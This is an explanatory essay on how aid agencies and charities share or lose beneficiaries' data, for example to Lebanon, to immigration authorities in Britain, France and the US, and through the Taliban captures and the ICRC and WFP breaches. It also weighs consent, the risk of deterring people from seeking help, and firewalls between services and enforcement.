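For years, Lebanon had asked UNHCR for its data on Syrian refugees, who made up about a quarter of the country's population by 2023. That August, UNHCR agreed to share it. The foreign minister, Abdallah Bou Habib, called the data "a sovereign right", arguing that any country needs to know who is on its territory, according to The National's *Lebanon says UN agency to share data on Syrian refugees* (2023). He also said the aim was to stop ineligible people from taking aid.

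Refugees feared that the data would reach Damascus. IANS's *UNHCR agrees to share Syrian refugees' data with Lebanon* notes that Lebanon had long wanted the data to organise returns with the Syrian authorities. Bashar al-Assad was then in power, and many of the refugees had fled his government, including men avoiding conscription. With a list of names in Lebanon, his government would have known who had left and roughly where they were living.

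According to UNHCR's *Statement on Data-sharing agreement* (2023), Lebanon promised at the start not to use the data for purposes contrary to international law. It also reaffirmed its commitment to non-refoulement, the rule against sending refugees back to a place where their life or freedom would be in danger. In November, UNHCR told refugees in a WhatsApp message, *Update on Data Sharing*, that it would transfer the data only once, to General Security, the Lebanese agency that controls borders and residence. UNHCR also said that the file would leave out contact details and people's area of origin in Syria, and that Lebanon would not share it with anyone else, including the Syrian government.

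UNHCR transferred the data in December 2023 and has published the exact fields, which it did not do in Bangladesh. They were each person's UNHCR number, name, father's and mother's first names, sex, date of birth, Lebanese governorate, place in the household, and a photograph for checking by eye. Leaving out addresses made it harder for Lebanese police to use the file to find people at home. Leaving out the area of origin probably gave less protection against the Syrian government, which could have looked up people's names, parents' names and dates of birth in its own civil records.

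It is not known whether the promises were enforceable. The Access Center for Human Rights (2023) objected that UNHCR had not disclosed the agreement's terms or properly addressed refugees' consent. The WhatsApp message reminded refugees that UNHCR had told them, when they first approached it, that it might need to share basic data with the government. The message did not ask for their consent. Refugees can object to UNHCR's use of their personal data, but UNHCR then stops considering them for aid.

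A Lebanese diplomatic source told L'Orient Today that General Security would also use the file within Lebanon, comparing the names of people receiving aid with those of people crossing the border to Syria. A refugee who goes back for a visit may lose refugee status. Some people who make such trips presumably don't need protection, but others may be attending a funeral or checking whether their house is still standing. In June 2024 the information minister called the data from the one-time transfer "incomplete" because they did not show when each refugee had entered Lebanon, L'Orient Today reported.

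There is no public evidence that General Security passed the file to Syria or used it to deport anyone. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, which removed the government that refugees feared most, but that was luck and not a result of the agreement.

### Hospital coordinates in Syria

In Syria the UN shared the locations of aid sites, rather than data about people, to protect the sites from attack. From 2014 OCHA ran a system called humanitarian deconfliction, known informally as the no-strike list. An aid organisation could send OCHA the coordinates of a clinic or warehouse, and OCHA would forward them to the American-led coalition, Russia and Turkey so that their pilots could avoid the site. OCHA expected Russia to inform its ally, the Syrian government. OCHA did not check the coordinates, and it warned participants that being on the list did not guarantee safety.

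A similar system seemed to work in Yemen, where OCHA had listed about 64,000 sites by late 2018, compared with 778 in Syria, according to the Century Foundation, an American think tank. The head of OCHA credited the list with largely sparing aid work from accidental harm. But such a list can only prevent accidents, and in Syria human rights groups and UN investigators had concluded that the government and its allies were bombing hospitals on purpose.

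In March 2018, twelve organisations gave the UN humanitarian office, OCHA, the coordinates of 60 health facilities in Syria. The Syrian American Medical Society's *SAMS and 11 Other Humanitarian Organizations Share Hospital Coordinates* (2018) describes the decision as a last resort, made only after the staff of each facility had agreed. The organisations expected the attacks to continue, but hoped that sharing the locations would deter some of them and that the UN would investigate the rest.

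When the Syrian government and Russia attacked the rebel-held northwest in late April 2019, the UN counted 25 attacks on 22 medical facilities in the first month. An official at the Syrian American Medical Society told The Century Foundation that nine clinics on the no-strike list were among those hit. *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, in The New York Times, later compiled a list of 182 no-strike sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them since April, all hospitals or clinics. The newspaper also obtained Russian air force recordings and the logs of people who track aircraft, which showed Russian pilots over four listed hospitals as bombs struck them, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

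These attacks show that the list didn't protect hospitals, but not that pilots used it to find them. The case that they did rests partly on what OCHA's head told the Security Council, that many listed sites other than hospitals had escaped attack. Munzer al-Khalil, the head of Idlib's health directorate, also said that the bombing became more precise after the hospitals shared their locations. But an attacker who wanted to destroy health care would have chosen hospitals with or without a list, and hospitals had already been targets for years. More than half of the facilities hit in that first month were not on the list. Aid officials told The New York Times they assumed that Russian and Syrian forces could find hospitals without it.

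The New York Times found that the list's coordinates for one hospital bombed in May 2019 pointed to an unrelated building about 765 metres away, so whoever bombed it must have found it some other way. One organisation had submitted wrong locations for 14 of its 19 sites, and nobody at OCHA noticed for eight months. Russia used such mistakes to argue that the list was full of deliberate disinformation, a claim that goes well beyond the evidence.

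### What the UN inquiry could establish

In August 2019 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up a board of inquiry into seven incidents. Most of what is known about its findings on the no-strike list comes from a summary of its report that he published in April 2020. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* excerpts the summary as a teaching case. The board found it highly probable that the Syrian government had carried out the air strike on a health centre in Rakaya Sijneh, and that the government or its allies had hit a surgical hospital in Kafr Nobol and a child protection centre in Ariha. It thought it plausible that they had also damaged a clinic in Kafr Nabutha. It thought rebel groups had probably attacked a fifth site, a Palestinian refugee camp near Aleppo where eleven people died.

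The board also found that the Rakaya Sijneh centre was treating patients when the bomb fell, although Syria had told the UN that militants had taken over every health facility in Idlib province. The board received no information that any military position was nearby. The coordinates that OCHA had sent to Russia for that centre, and for those in Kafr Nabutha and Ariha, were accurate.

But the board could not visit any of the sites, because the Syrian government didn't answer its requests, and it considered the evidence about who carried out the attacks inconclusive. UN News (2020) reports that the board made no findings on legal responsibility. The board left out one bombed hospital that was neither on the list nor supported by the UN, and it did not name Russia as the attacker in any of the incidents. Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital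 Attacks Inquiry* reports criticism of the failure to name Russia, but argues that the board's worst failing was not addressing the UN's own role.

The board never learned whether Russia had passed the coordinates to Syria, which is the most important gap in the evidence on whether the data did harm. If Syria didn't have them, its air force could not have used them either to target the hospitals or to avoid them. OCHA's system relied on Russia to pass the coordinates on, but OCHA could not see whether it did. The board recommended that OCHA notify every party directly, unless an organisation objected for security reasons, and ask each to confirm receipt. By then OCHA had started to map the coordinates it received and send them back for checking. Doctors in the northwest had already lost patience, and in 2019, according to The Independent, they decided to stop giving the UN the locations of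 their facilities.

### Consent, second uses and recall

Under UNHCR's rule, consent counts only if a person can refuse without suffering for it. Refusing may have carried no penalty in Bangladesh, but that doesn't help a refugee who believes the family will lose its food. Human Rights Watch recommended collecting data for returns separately from registration for aid, so that nobody would have to answer a question about Myanmar while applying for an aid card. That would probably have helped the refugees in Bangladesh, but not the Kenyan children, whose parents or other relatives decided for them, or the refugees in Lebanon, who had to give up aid if they objected.

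Explaining the risks is not always enough either. The Syrian doctors understood the danger better than the UN did, but al-Khalil said many donors would not fund a hospital that stayed off the list, so in practice "we did not have much of an option". When people depend on the organisation that is asking, their agreement is poor evidence that sharing is safe. The organisation has to judge the safety for itself and refuse to share if it is unsafe, even if everyone has agreed.

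Function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, is sometimes hard to foresee. A clerk registering a hungry child at Dadaab in the 1990s had little reason to think that the entry would determine, more than a decade later, whether the child could sit an exam. The second use was easier to foresee in the Rohingya case, because Bangladesh and Myanmar had already agreed to check refugees for return and had mentioned using UN agencies' data. Only the refugees were surprised, and UNHCR could have prevented that by clearly explaining how their data might be used.

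Of the people in these four cases, only the Kenyans have had any success in getting their data taken back. They had to sue, and could do so because their own government held the records and its courts could give it orders. Human Rights Watch asked UNHCR to let refugees in Bangladesh withdraw their consent later, but once Myanmar had the lists, withdrawing would have changed only the copy in Bangladesh, whose courts cannot make Myanmar delete the 828,824 names. In Lebanon, the data was transferred only once, so General Security at least did not automatically learn about people who registered afterwards. UNHCR has not publicly given a date by which Lebanon must delete the data it already has.

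## What happens when charities share clients' data with immigration authorities?

A charity that shelters migrants in its own country rarely works between two armies, so sharing data seldom breaches its neutrality in the military sense. The greater threat is to its independence, because the government that wants its clients' names often also funds the shelter. Immigration is also politically controversial, so migrants may think a charity has taken a side if it helps to enforce the rules, and ministers may think so if it refuses.

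Publicly funded services have to keep records. A shelter that the state pays by the night must show who slept there, and an outreach team must log whom it met and where, so that the council can judge whether its money is getting people off the streets. Immigration officers can use these records to find where a person without an address is sleeping, which they otherwise struggle to do. British councils obtained charities' cooperation through contracts, France passed a law, and an American agency stopped paying its grants.

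### Outreach teams in London

From early 2010, Home Office immigration teams worked alongside outreach workers from homelessness charities in London. Many of the people they met were Eastern Europeans with limited rights to benefits, so the charities often had no bed to offer them. Officers gave out letters warning people that the Home Office might detain them and send them home if they kept sleeping rough and refused the alternatives.

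St Mungo's, one of the largest of these charities, later examined its own conduct in *A review into St Mungo's approach to working with Home Office enforcement* (2019). Its workers had seen the letters as a way to persuade people to accept help before they came to serious harm. Some people were living in camps strewn with human faeces, and outreach managers had heard of people drinking hand gel from hospitals. The letters also left time to act, which workers used to send the Home Office payslips and tenancy agreements showing that clients had a right to stay.

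In May 2016 the UK government began to treat sleeping rough alone as an abuse of EU free movement rights, so officers could detain people much sooner. Corporate Watch's *The Round-Up* (2017), an investigation by a campaigning research group, described patrols several nights a week that depended on charities, councils and the Mayor of London. In July 2016, St Mungo's outreach managers agreed to stop sharing clients' details without consent. According to the minutes, councils would give the Home Office the information instead, which the managers thought would protect the charity. This protected clients much less, because a council could still learn about them from the outreach team it funded.

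The review found that between 2014 and July 2016 several St Mungo's teams had routinely given the Home Office names, nationalities, dates of birth and locations. The Home Office later detained some of these people and removed them from the country. One of the charity's 18 outreach teams continued until February 2017, partly because its council expected it to, while St Mungo's publicly described a different policy. The Week's *Homelessness charity helped deport rough sleepers* reports that the charity admitted some council contracts specified work with immigration teams.

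St Mungo's said it had found no evidence that detention or removal had harmed any particular client, beyond the distress of being held. This is weak reassurance, because the charity did not know what had happened to people after they left, and because one of its own executives, though not one who managed outreach, had carried out the review.

In December 2017 the High Court ruled that the government's policy was unlawful, and the Home Office stopped the operations. Privacy International's *UK's St Mungo's homelessness charity helped immigration authorities deport migrant rough sleepers* reports that the government was to pay hundreds of thousands of pounds in compensation. In September 2018 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found it likely that St Mungo's had reported migrants to enforcement teams during 2017. But the regulator accepted that the sharing was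 lawful because the teams were performing a public function for the councils, even though the policy it served was unlawful. The charity regulator had no concerns about St Mungo's independence. St Mungo's apologised, as Inside Housing's *St Mungo's apologises for sharing information on migrant rough sleepers* reported, and it now gives the Home Office a client's details only with informed consent or under a legal obligation.

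The Home Office tried again with a service that would check homeless migrants' immigration status. Liberty, a human rights group, obtained emails about it dated December 2018 to May 2019. A draft agreement described outreach workers as performing the "public task" of "delivering immigration controls", which would let them refer people without consent. The service promised to establish within 24 hours whether a person could claim housing support, but people with no right to remain could face deportation. *Rough sleepers' data shared with Home Office by councils and charities* reports that the service received people's details 85 times between October 2020 and December 2021.

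### French shelters and the Council of State

In France, anyone in distress has a right to emergency shelter, regardless of immigration status. In December 2017, two ministers told prefects, the state's local representatives, to send teams into shelters to check residents' immigration status. A federation of homelessness charities and 27 other associations asked the Council of State, the highest administrative court, to stop the checks.

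In an interim order on 20 February 2018, the Conseil d'État (2018) refused to suspend the circular, and it rejected the full challenge on 11 April. The associations still gained something, because the judges read the circular narrowly. The teams could not compel residents or shelter managers to cooperate, and could take information only from people who agreed to talk to them.

Parliament then gave the government a firmer legal basis with a law of September 2018. It requires the offices that allocate emergency beds to send the immigration office, OFII, a monthly list of the asylum seekers and recognised refugees in those beds. An instruction of 4 July 2019, published by the French health ministry (2019), set out the procedure. The list does not cover people who have never applied for asylum. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government argued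 that shelter remained open to everyone and that the lists would help move asylum seekers into dedicated centres, where they would get legal and social support.

That benefit depends on the centres having room. France's human rights commission raised the problem in its *Avis sur l'instruction ministérielle relative à la coopération* (CNCDH, 2019), since asylum seekers were in ordinary shelters largely because the dedicated system was short of places. The associations went back to court, and the Conseil d'État (2019) rejected their challenge on 6 November. Their case was harder than in 2018 because a statute now required the lists.

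An asylum seeker on the list is in France legally but may not be a year later if the claim fails, and by then OFII will know which shelter the person was using. Both challenges were brought within months of the instructions, so they relied on what the transfers might lead to, not on a known deportation. Shelters were still unsure of their duties years later. FAS IdF (2024), their federation in the Paris region, issued advice on requests for residents' data and offered to help members draft their replies.

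### Therapists' notes in American deportation cases

The United States places migrant children who arrive without a parent in shelters, where they see therapists. Charities run many of these shelters under contract to the Office of Refugee Resettlement. In February 2020 Hannah Dreier reported in The Washington Post that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, had used notes from these therapy sessions against the children in court. Kevin Euceda, a teenager from Honduras, had told a shelter therapist about being forced to work for a gang as a child. ICE's lawyers cited the therapist's notes as a reason to keep him locked up and deport him.

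Professional bodies for psychologists condemned the practice. This is the domestic case with the clearest link between what a client said in confidence and the consequences, because the record itself appeared in court. It also shows that a therapist's promise of confidentiality gives little protection if the therapist's employer has to send its files to a government office.

In 2018 the refugee office formally agreed to share more information with the immigration agencies, including details of relatives who offered to take children in. Between July and November that year, ICE arrested 170 potential sponsors and people connected with them, most of whom had no criminal record. The Biden administration ended the agreement in March 2021. In March 2025 the Trump administration removed a rule that had barred the refugee office from passing on sponsors' immigration status for enforcement. The change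 did not apply to therapists' notes.

### The demand for migrants' names in March 2025

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran a grant programme that repaid cities and charities for sheltering migrants whom the Department of Homeland Security had released at the border. On 11 March 2025, FEMA wrote to tell recipients that they might have broken laws against encouraging illegal immigration. It gave them 30 days to supply the names and contact details of the migrants they had helped (The Texas Tribune, 2025). It also asked for a detailed list of services and withheld payments during its review (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *FEMA withholds Shelter and Services Program payments to migrant shelters pending review*, 2025). Federal prosecutors subpoenaed shelters in New York at around the same time.

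inewsource's *Trump admin suggests migrant shelters in San Diego violated smuggling laws* (2025) reports that Catholic Charities in San Diego had served more than 252,000 migrants in about two and a half years and had received about $70 million in federal grants over two fiscal years for its work in San Diego County. Its leaders were still reviewing the letter. The city of San Antonio and its local Catholic Charities both told Texas Public Radio (2025) that they would comply.

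FEMA could reasonably ask for proof that the people it had paid for existed, but an auditor could have checked a sample of files at each shelter. The government already had records of the people it had released, though the lists could add more recent contact details and the names of the organisations that had helped them. The accusation of smuggling also seemed inconsistent with what other parts of the government were doing. In May, Arab News' *Trump administration releases people to shelters it threatened to prosecute* (2025) reported that officials were still sending migrants to the border shelters.

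FEMA cancelled the programme's grants that spring, and several local governments sued for the money. The cancellation ended the programme but did not erase any lists that shelters had already sent. FEMA has not published how many lists it received or what it did with them, and no deportation has been publicly traced to a list.

### Opening homelessness records to the police

On 24 July 2025 President Trump signed an order on homelessness, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (White House, 2025). Under section 5(e), the Department of Housing and Urban Development must "allow or require" the organisations it funds to collect health information from everyone they help. It must also make them share this information with law enforcement "in circumstances permitted by law" and use it to connect people to medical care. The section does not mention immigration, but ICE is a law enforcement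 agency, and many homeless people have reasons other than their immigration status to fear the police.

Organisations that take HUD's homelessness grants generally enter their clients' data in a shared local database, the Homeless Management Information System. HUD's 2004 privacy standards allow these organisations to answer some police requests but don't require them to. The order points towards making disclosure compulsory, but only "to the extent permitted by law", so existing privacy statutes still apply.

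HUD has so far pursued the order mainly through its grant conditions. In December 2025, a court blocked its first attempt, a funding notice issued that November. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Supplemental Complaint* (2026) quotes the terms of the second notice, which was issued on 1 June 2026 and covered about $4 billion. Local coalitions of homelessness organisations could earn 14 points by proving that they cooperated with efforts such as clearing encampments and sharing information under the law on registering sex offenders. New street outreach projects could earn one of the six points they needed by helping police enforce bans on public camping. Grantees also had to comply with an executive order against subsidising illegal immigration. These terms do not require shelters to hand over health records.

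The notice has been in and out of force since then:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | A federal court in Rhode Island vacated the notice because HUD had skipped public consultation |
| September | An appeals court let HUD go ahead with collecting applications |
| 20 November | The Rhode Island court struck down "key provisions" |
| Late November | The plaintiffs were expecting the government to appeal |

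The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Court sides with coalition challenging latest efforts to politicize homelessness funding grants* reports the first ruling. *Many in CT could lose housing as court OKs HUD funding changes* (Nehme, 2026) covers the appeal, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Five Ways HUD's Continuum of Care Funding Notices Would Undermine Effective Homelessness* (2026) explains that HUD could review the applications while the case continued. The announcement of the November ruling, shared by Derouin (2026) in *A Key Victory—and What We Do Next*, does not list the provisions. The court held that HUD had put the administration's policies ahead of the criteria set by Congress. That reasoning could apply to the 14 points, but it is too early to assume that condition is no longer in force. The executive order remains in place because the lawsuit challenges the notice.

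HUD has also moved to share more of the records it holds. PolicyRisk's *HUD to Spill Your Data to Cops in Crime Hunts* (2026) summarises an April notice of a change that would let HUD pass these records to agencies investigating civil or criminal offences, starting after public comments closed on 28 May. The change does not directly open the shelters' databases. Local bodies run those, and HUD mostly receives totals from them.

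### Do people stay away?

The domestic cases contain very little evidence on this. Some outreach workers at St Mungo's believed migrants had begun to avoid them or become hostile because of their joint work with the Home Office. Others, including the staff who worked with the most EU citizens, thought the cooperation kept vulnerable people safer. Nobody counted how many people hid from the teams, and it would have been hard to do so.

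Research on fear of immigration enforcement in general is stronger. *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018), by the economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang, examines Secure Communities, an American programme that ran from 2008 to 2014. When local police arrested someone, the programme sent the person's fingerprints to the immigration authorities, who could ask the jail to hold anyone they wanted to deport. It led to about 380,000 removals.

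The government introduced the programme in different counties at different times, so Alsan and Yang could compare counties with and without it. They tested whether Hispanic households became less likely to claim food stamps, relative to other households, once it began. The programme was already running everywhere when the government's new health insurance marketplaces opened in late 2013, so to study insurance they used differences in how intensively it operated. They focused on Hispanic citizens, whom the government could not deport.

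Enrolment among these citizens fell significantly, in the statistical sense, for both food stamps and health insurance. The falls were largest in households that mixed citizens with non-citizens and in areas where fear of deportation was greatest. Enrolment changed little among Hispanic households in "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Fear explains this pattern better than ignorance of the benefits or embarrassment about claiming them, because there is no obvious reason for either to change when the police start forwarding fingerprints.

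In a late 2025 survey of immigrants across the United States by the health research group KFF and The New York Times, 41 percent worried that they or a relative could be detained or deported, up from 26 percent in 2023. About one in seven said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January because of concerns about immigration status. Among those who were probably undocumented, the share was nearly half. People may exaggerate or misremember what they have avoided, but their answers point in the same direction as Alsan and Yang's enrolment data.

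Both kinds of research measure fear of immigration enforcement rather than what happens when an NGO shares its data. Secure Communities used fingerprints from arrests, and the benefits studied were government programmes. Frightened families might prefer a charity to a welfare office, so enforcement could increase the charity's caseload until people learned that it was sharing data too. The Pakistani vaccination study is closer in one respect, because a health service there had actually been used as a cover for spying. Migrants also have some grounds for suspicion, since American enforcement software now draws on health records.

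### Why a small risk can be enough

Suppose deportation would harm someone 200 times as much as a charity's help would benefit them. Registering with the charity is then worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to deportation is below one in 200, or 0.5 percent. Someone who believes the chance is higher will stay away.

People decide based on the risk they believe they face. Suppose the true risk is one in 1,000. The expected loss from registering is then only 20, and the person would be better off accepting help. But clients can't observe the true risk. If a news story about one charity raises their guess to 2 percent, the expected loss becomes 400, four times what the help is worth. They may then avoid even charities that have never shared a client's name. Real people don't do these sums, and many would be more cautious than the calculation implies, because no number of free meals makes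 up for deportation.

The same arithmetic explains why people facing hunger register despite the risk. If a family has no other food, help might be worth 5,000 to it, and the threshold rises to 25 percent, so parents would still sign up if they thought there was a one in five chance that the list would reach the police. The Rohingya man who agreed to share his data because he needed the Smart Card was making this kind of choice. High enrolment therefore does not prove that people trust an organisation, since they may register only because they badly need what it provides.

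Distrust should first reduce the use of services that people can put off, such as check-ups, vaccinations and legal advice. A charity checking whether its data policy is frightening people would learn more from attendance at these services than from the length of its food queue, though it would need to rule out other causes of a drop, such as nearby raids or a cancelled bus route.

### The firewall

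A firewall is a rule that data people give to obtain a service may not be passed to police or immigration enforcement. It is meant to lower the risk clients perceive, so it must be simple enough for them to understand and strict enough for them to believe. The Council of Europe's anti-racism commission recommended firewalls in 2016 for services including health care, education and housing.

American law contains a narrow safeguard. The statute summarised in PolicyRisk's *Protection of Personally Identifying Information by Victim Service Providers* forbids grant-funded organisations that serve victims of domestic violence and similar crimes from entering identifying details in the shared homelessness database. HUD can require only data that has been coded, encrypted or stripped of identities. Other shelters have procedures instead. In Minnesota, Ward's *HMIS data requests from courts or law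 enforcement* tells staff never to answer a request for client information on their own. They must pass it to managers, who check with the database's administrators whether it is valid. This prevents a worker from giving in to a persuasive officer, but it cannot block a valid court order.

A firewall also has to cover everyone who receives the data. Under its current policy, St Mungo's sends information about safeguarding concerns only to the council's safeguarding team, not directly to the Home Office. This is much better than its 2016 arrangement, but it still relies on the council not to pass the information on. The charity's promises cover only its own staff, so binding the council would take a law or an enforceable contract.

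### Should public money carry a duty to cooperate?

Some people think a firewall lets charities undermine laws that voters chose. An elected government sets immigration policy, and taxpayers fund both the shelters and the officers. On this view, a charity that accepts $70 million in public money shouldn't decide which laws to help enforce, and it can refuse the money if it objects. A strict firewall can also protect dangerous people. A family shelter has good reason to want to know whether a new resident is a registered sex offender, and officers looking for a trafficker may need to know who is sleeping next to the victim.

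The argument for sharing data is stronger for specific crimes than for whole client lists. A charity already has to obey a warrant for a named suspect, and a firewall between its services and immigration enforcement can still allow staff to report an immediate danger to someone's life. An authority that demands every client's name treats people as suspects because they asked for a bed. Taxpayers also fund outreach teams to find people who are sleeping outside, and they get less for their money if those people hide. If infectious patients avoid a clinic, their neighbours face a higher risk of infection, including neighbours who favour strict enforcement.

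A charity with private donors can refuse the money, but this does little for clients if no other shelter is open. The disagreement is partly about values, since some people would accept emptier shelters in return for more deportations. It is also about how many people the shared data helps the authorities to find, and how many others stay away as a result. Nobody has measured either number, including in the British cases. St Mungo's could confirm that the Home Office had removed some people whose details its teams had shared, but it noted that the Home Office detained and removed many others without any help from outreach workers.

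## Can a state obtain aid data without the organisation's agreement?

A firewall governs only what an organisation's own staff hand over. Even if they refuse every request, a government can seize the organisation's computers when it captures territory, hack into them, or order a company that stores, carries or analyses the data to hand it over. The organisation may never learn that the company has complied.

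### What the Taliban captured in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, they inherited the records of a government that had spent years collecting biometric data with foreign money. The Intercept reported on 17 August that the Taliban had seized some HIIDE devices, handheld scanners that American troops had used to record fingerprints, irises and faces. Two weeks later, MIT Technology Review argued that the Afghan government's own databases were more dangerous because they held far more information about each person.

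The most detailed database was the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, which held about half a million records on the army and police. The United States had funded it to stop commanders from claiming wages for soldiers who did not exist, much as an aid agency checks that nobody collects two rations. Each record had around 40 fields, including the names of relatives and of the tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit.

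| System | Who ran it | What it held | Evidence of Taliban use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIIDE scanners | US military | Fingerprints, iris scans and face images | The Taliban seized some, and one commander claimed to be using them |
| Automated Biometric Identification System | Afghan interior ministry | Biometrics of security forces, detainees and others | The same commander claimed to have access |
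| Personnel and Pay System | Afghan defence and interior ministries | About 500,000 soldiers and police | No public proof |
| Electronic identity card (e-Tazkira) | Afghan statistics authority | Identity details and biometrics of millions of citizens | The Taliban government still issues the cards |
| Iris checks on returning refugees | UNHCR | Iris codes, at first without names | No public evidence of capture |

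The commander made his claim to a news agency in August 2021 and may have been boasting. In March 2022 Human Rights Watch quoted a former military commander who said the Taliban had scanned his fingerprints and irises in detention. His account suggests the Taliban were collecting biometrics, but not that they had matched his against a captured database. They had shown an interest in such matching years earlier. In 2016 Afghan media reported that Taliban fighters had stopped buses near Kunduz, checked passengers on a biometric reader to find members of the security forces, and killed some of them.

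The clearest documented use of captured data was in Afghanistan, where Human Rights Watch reported in November 2021 that the Taliban had used employment records left by the former government to find people to arrest and execute. The UN mission in Afghanistan later counted at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and security force members between the takeover and June 2023. Neither organisation attributed the killings as a whole to a database, and neighbours in a small town can also identify a former policeman.

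The captured records may also have reduced the harm done by a later leak. In 2022 a British official accidentally sent out a spreadsheet of about 18,700 people who had applied to move to the UK, many because they had worked with British forces. Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant who reviewed the leak for the British government, concluded in 2025 that the Taliban already had so much information from the former government that the spreadsheet was unlikely to add much.

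UNHCR had scanned the irises of returning Afghan refugees since 2002 to stop anyone from claiming a grant twice, and WFP also kept registers. Both agencies stayed in Afghanistan after the Taliban takeover and kept their systems, whereas the Americans abandoned theirs. The investigations by Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review do not describe the Taliban seizing either agency's register. Human Rights Watch noted that UN agencies and the World Bank had funded or helped to build some of the state's systems, so aid money had contributed to what the Taliban captured.

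In Yemen, the Houthi armed group took phones, computers and servers when it raided a UN compound in Sanaa in October 2025, a UN official told the Associated Press. Nobody has said publicly what the servers held or whether the Houthis could read them. The raid happened despite the treaty that makes UN archives inviolable. It also exposes a weakness in WFP's compromise on biometric registration in the north, because whoever controls the building that houses a server in Yemen can take the server.

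Encryption helps protect aid data if the keys are stored separately from the data. It helps less if a local employee knows the password and an armed group can arrest that employee, as the Houthis have arrested dozens of UN staff.

### The intrusion at the ICRC

On 18 January 2022 the ICRC found that hackers had been inside its servers since 9 November 2021. The servers held data on more than 515,000 people, which at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected. Most were people the Movement was helping to find or contact relatives, including people separated by war, missing people and prisoners. The records included names, locations and contact details.

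According to the ICRC's account, published that February, the hackers used a known flaw in a password-management program. The manufacturer had released a fix in September 2021, but the ICRC had not installed it in time. The hackers then posed as legitimate users and administrators, which let them reach the data even though it was encrypted. They had written some of their code to run only on particular ICRC servers, so the ICRC concluded that they had targeted it deliberately.

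The ICRC presumed that the hackers had copied the data, but said it had found no sign that anyone had published or traded it. Nobody demanded a ransom. The ICRC did not name an attacker. The effort involved suggests that the attacker wanted the information or later access to it. The attacker could have been a government or a criminal group working for one, but this is an inference from the method.

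The organisation announced the breach a day after discovering it, then spent months trying to tell the people affected by phone, letter and hotline. It also took the tracing system offline, which delayed the search for missing relatives. That delay is a documented harm, but no one has publicly linked an arrest or attack to the stolen records. A government hunting a deserter could still learn a lot from a file showing where his mother lived and that she had asked the Red Cross to find him.

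### The Gaza breach of May 2026

The attack on WFP's registration portal in Gaza exposed data that people had entered themselves to get food or cash. Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the data included names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations down to the neighbourhood. WFP said the breach affected about 600,000 households. Gaza has a little over two million people, so this would cover nearly everyone, at an average of under four people per household. The number of separate families may be lower if some registered more than once.

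The attack took place on 14 May. An anonymous whistleblower told Goldberg and Loy that an independent expert had warned WFP of weaknesses in the system two days earlier, through WFP's feedback channel for aid recipients. By this account, the Palestine office passed the warning to headquarters in Rome, where the cybersecurity team replied on the day of the attack that it had fixed the problem. WFP noticed the breach a day or two later. WFP confirmed the date of the attack but did not answer questions about the rest of the timeline, so this account of the warning comes from one unnamed source. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, in *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), refers instead to a warning from WFP's own staff, which may be a garbled version of the same story.

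WFP told people in Gaza on 31 May, 17 days after the attack, in a message on Telegram. 7amleh compares this with a 72-hour benchmark for reporting breaches. Under the GDPR, which does not bind WFP, 72 hours is the deadline for telling a regulator. The people affected must be told "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high, and 17 days is hard to defend under that test too. The whistleblower also said WFP had not assessed the danger to people in Gaza by the time it told them.

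Earlier notice would have helped only a little. People could have been wary of callers pretending to be from WFP, and some could have changed their phone numbers. But they couldn't have changed their identity numbers, and most families in Gaza can't realistically move home to escape a database. Aaron Martin, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who advises aid organisations, told Goldberg and Loy that it was unclear what people were supposed to do with the information "besides freak out".

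Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Israel had an obvious interest in the data, having demanded lists of aid workers. It already holds the population registry, so the useful part would be people's current phone numbers and neighbourhoods after two years of displacement. Hamas, a local militia or fraudsters could also have used these details. None of this is evidence of who broke in.

The cybersecurity publication teiss reported that WFP brought in outside experts to help investigate. Tech for Bad, a group that campaigns against technology companies' role in aid, wrote in its petition *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026) that WFP had reopened the portal by August, before the investigation had finished. The group also complained that WFP had declined to give technical details. No findings published since then have established how the attackers got in, whether they copied the data,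 or who has it. The absence of a known victim is weak reassurance, because a family could not know that a raid or a threatening call had begun with its food registration.

### WFP and Palantir

WFP's critics have worried for longer about Palantir, a company WFP chose to work with. Palantir, which had drawn Houthi suspicion in Yemen, got early funding from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm. It ran a pilot for WFP in 2017, and in February 2019 the two announced a five-year partnership worth $45 million. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from civil society groups, describes that agreement as pro bono and says WFP contracted for a further $2.5 million in related support between 2017 and 2024.

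DOTS, the platform from the partnership, runs on Palantir's Foundry software. It combines WFP's data on purchases, stocks, lorries, warehouses, partner organisations and deliveries, which had been kept in separate systems. Staff can use it to see when a route is likely to close or a warehouse to run short, and move food in time. When it announced the deal, WFP was buying three million tonnes of food a year and argued that small efficiencies at that scale would save a lot of money. Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics* records WFP's claim that the pilot had already saved $30 million. That would feed two million people for a month at the cost WFP planned for Yemen in 2019, about $15 per person a month.

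WFP has said from the start that Palantir would not receive data linked to individuals. Domaining Africa's *New UN deal with data mining firm Palantir raises privacy concerns*, a republished news report from 2019, adds that records of distributions would go into the system, which could flag anomalies in where and how people collected aid. In 2026 Jean-Martin Bauer, a WFP director, told a UN committee that the Palantir software processed "no beneficiary data, no personal identifying information". WFP management repeated the assurance in a letter to staff.

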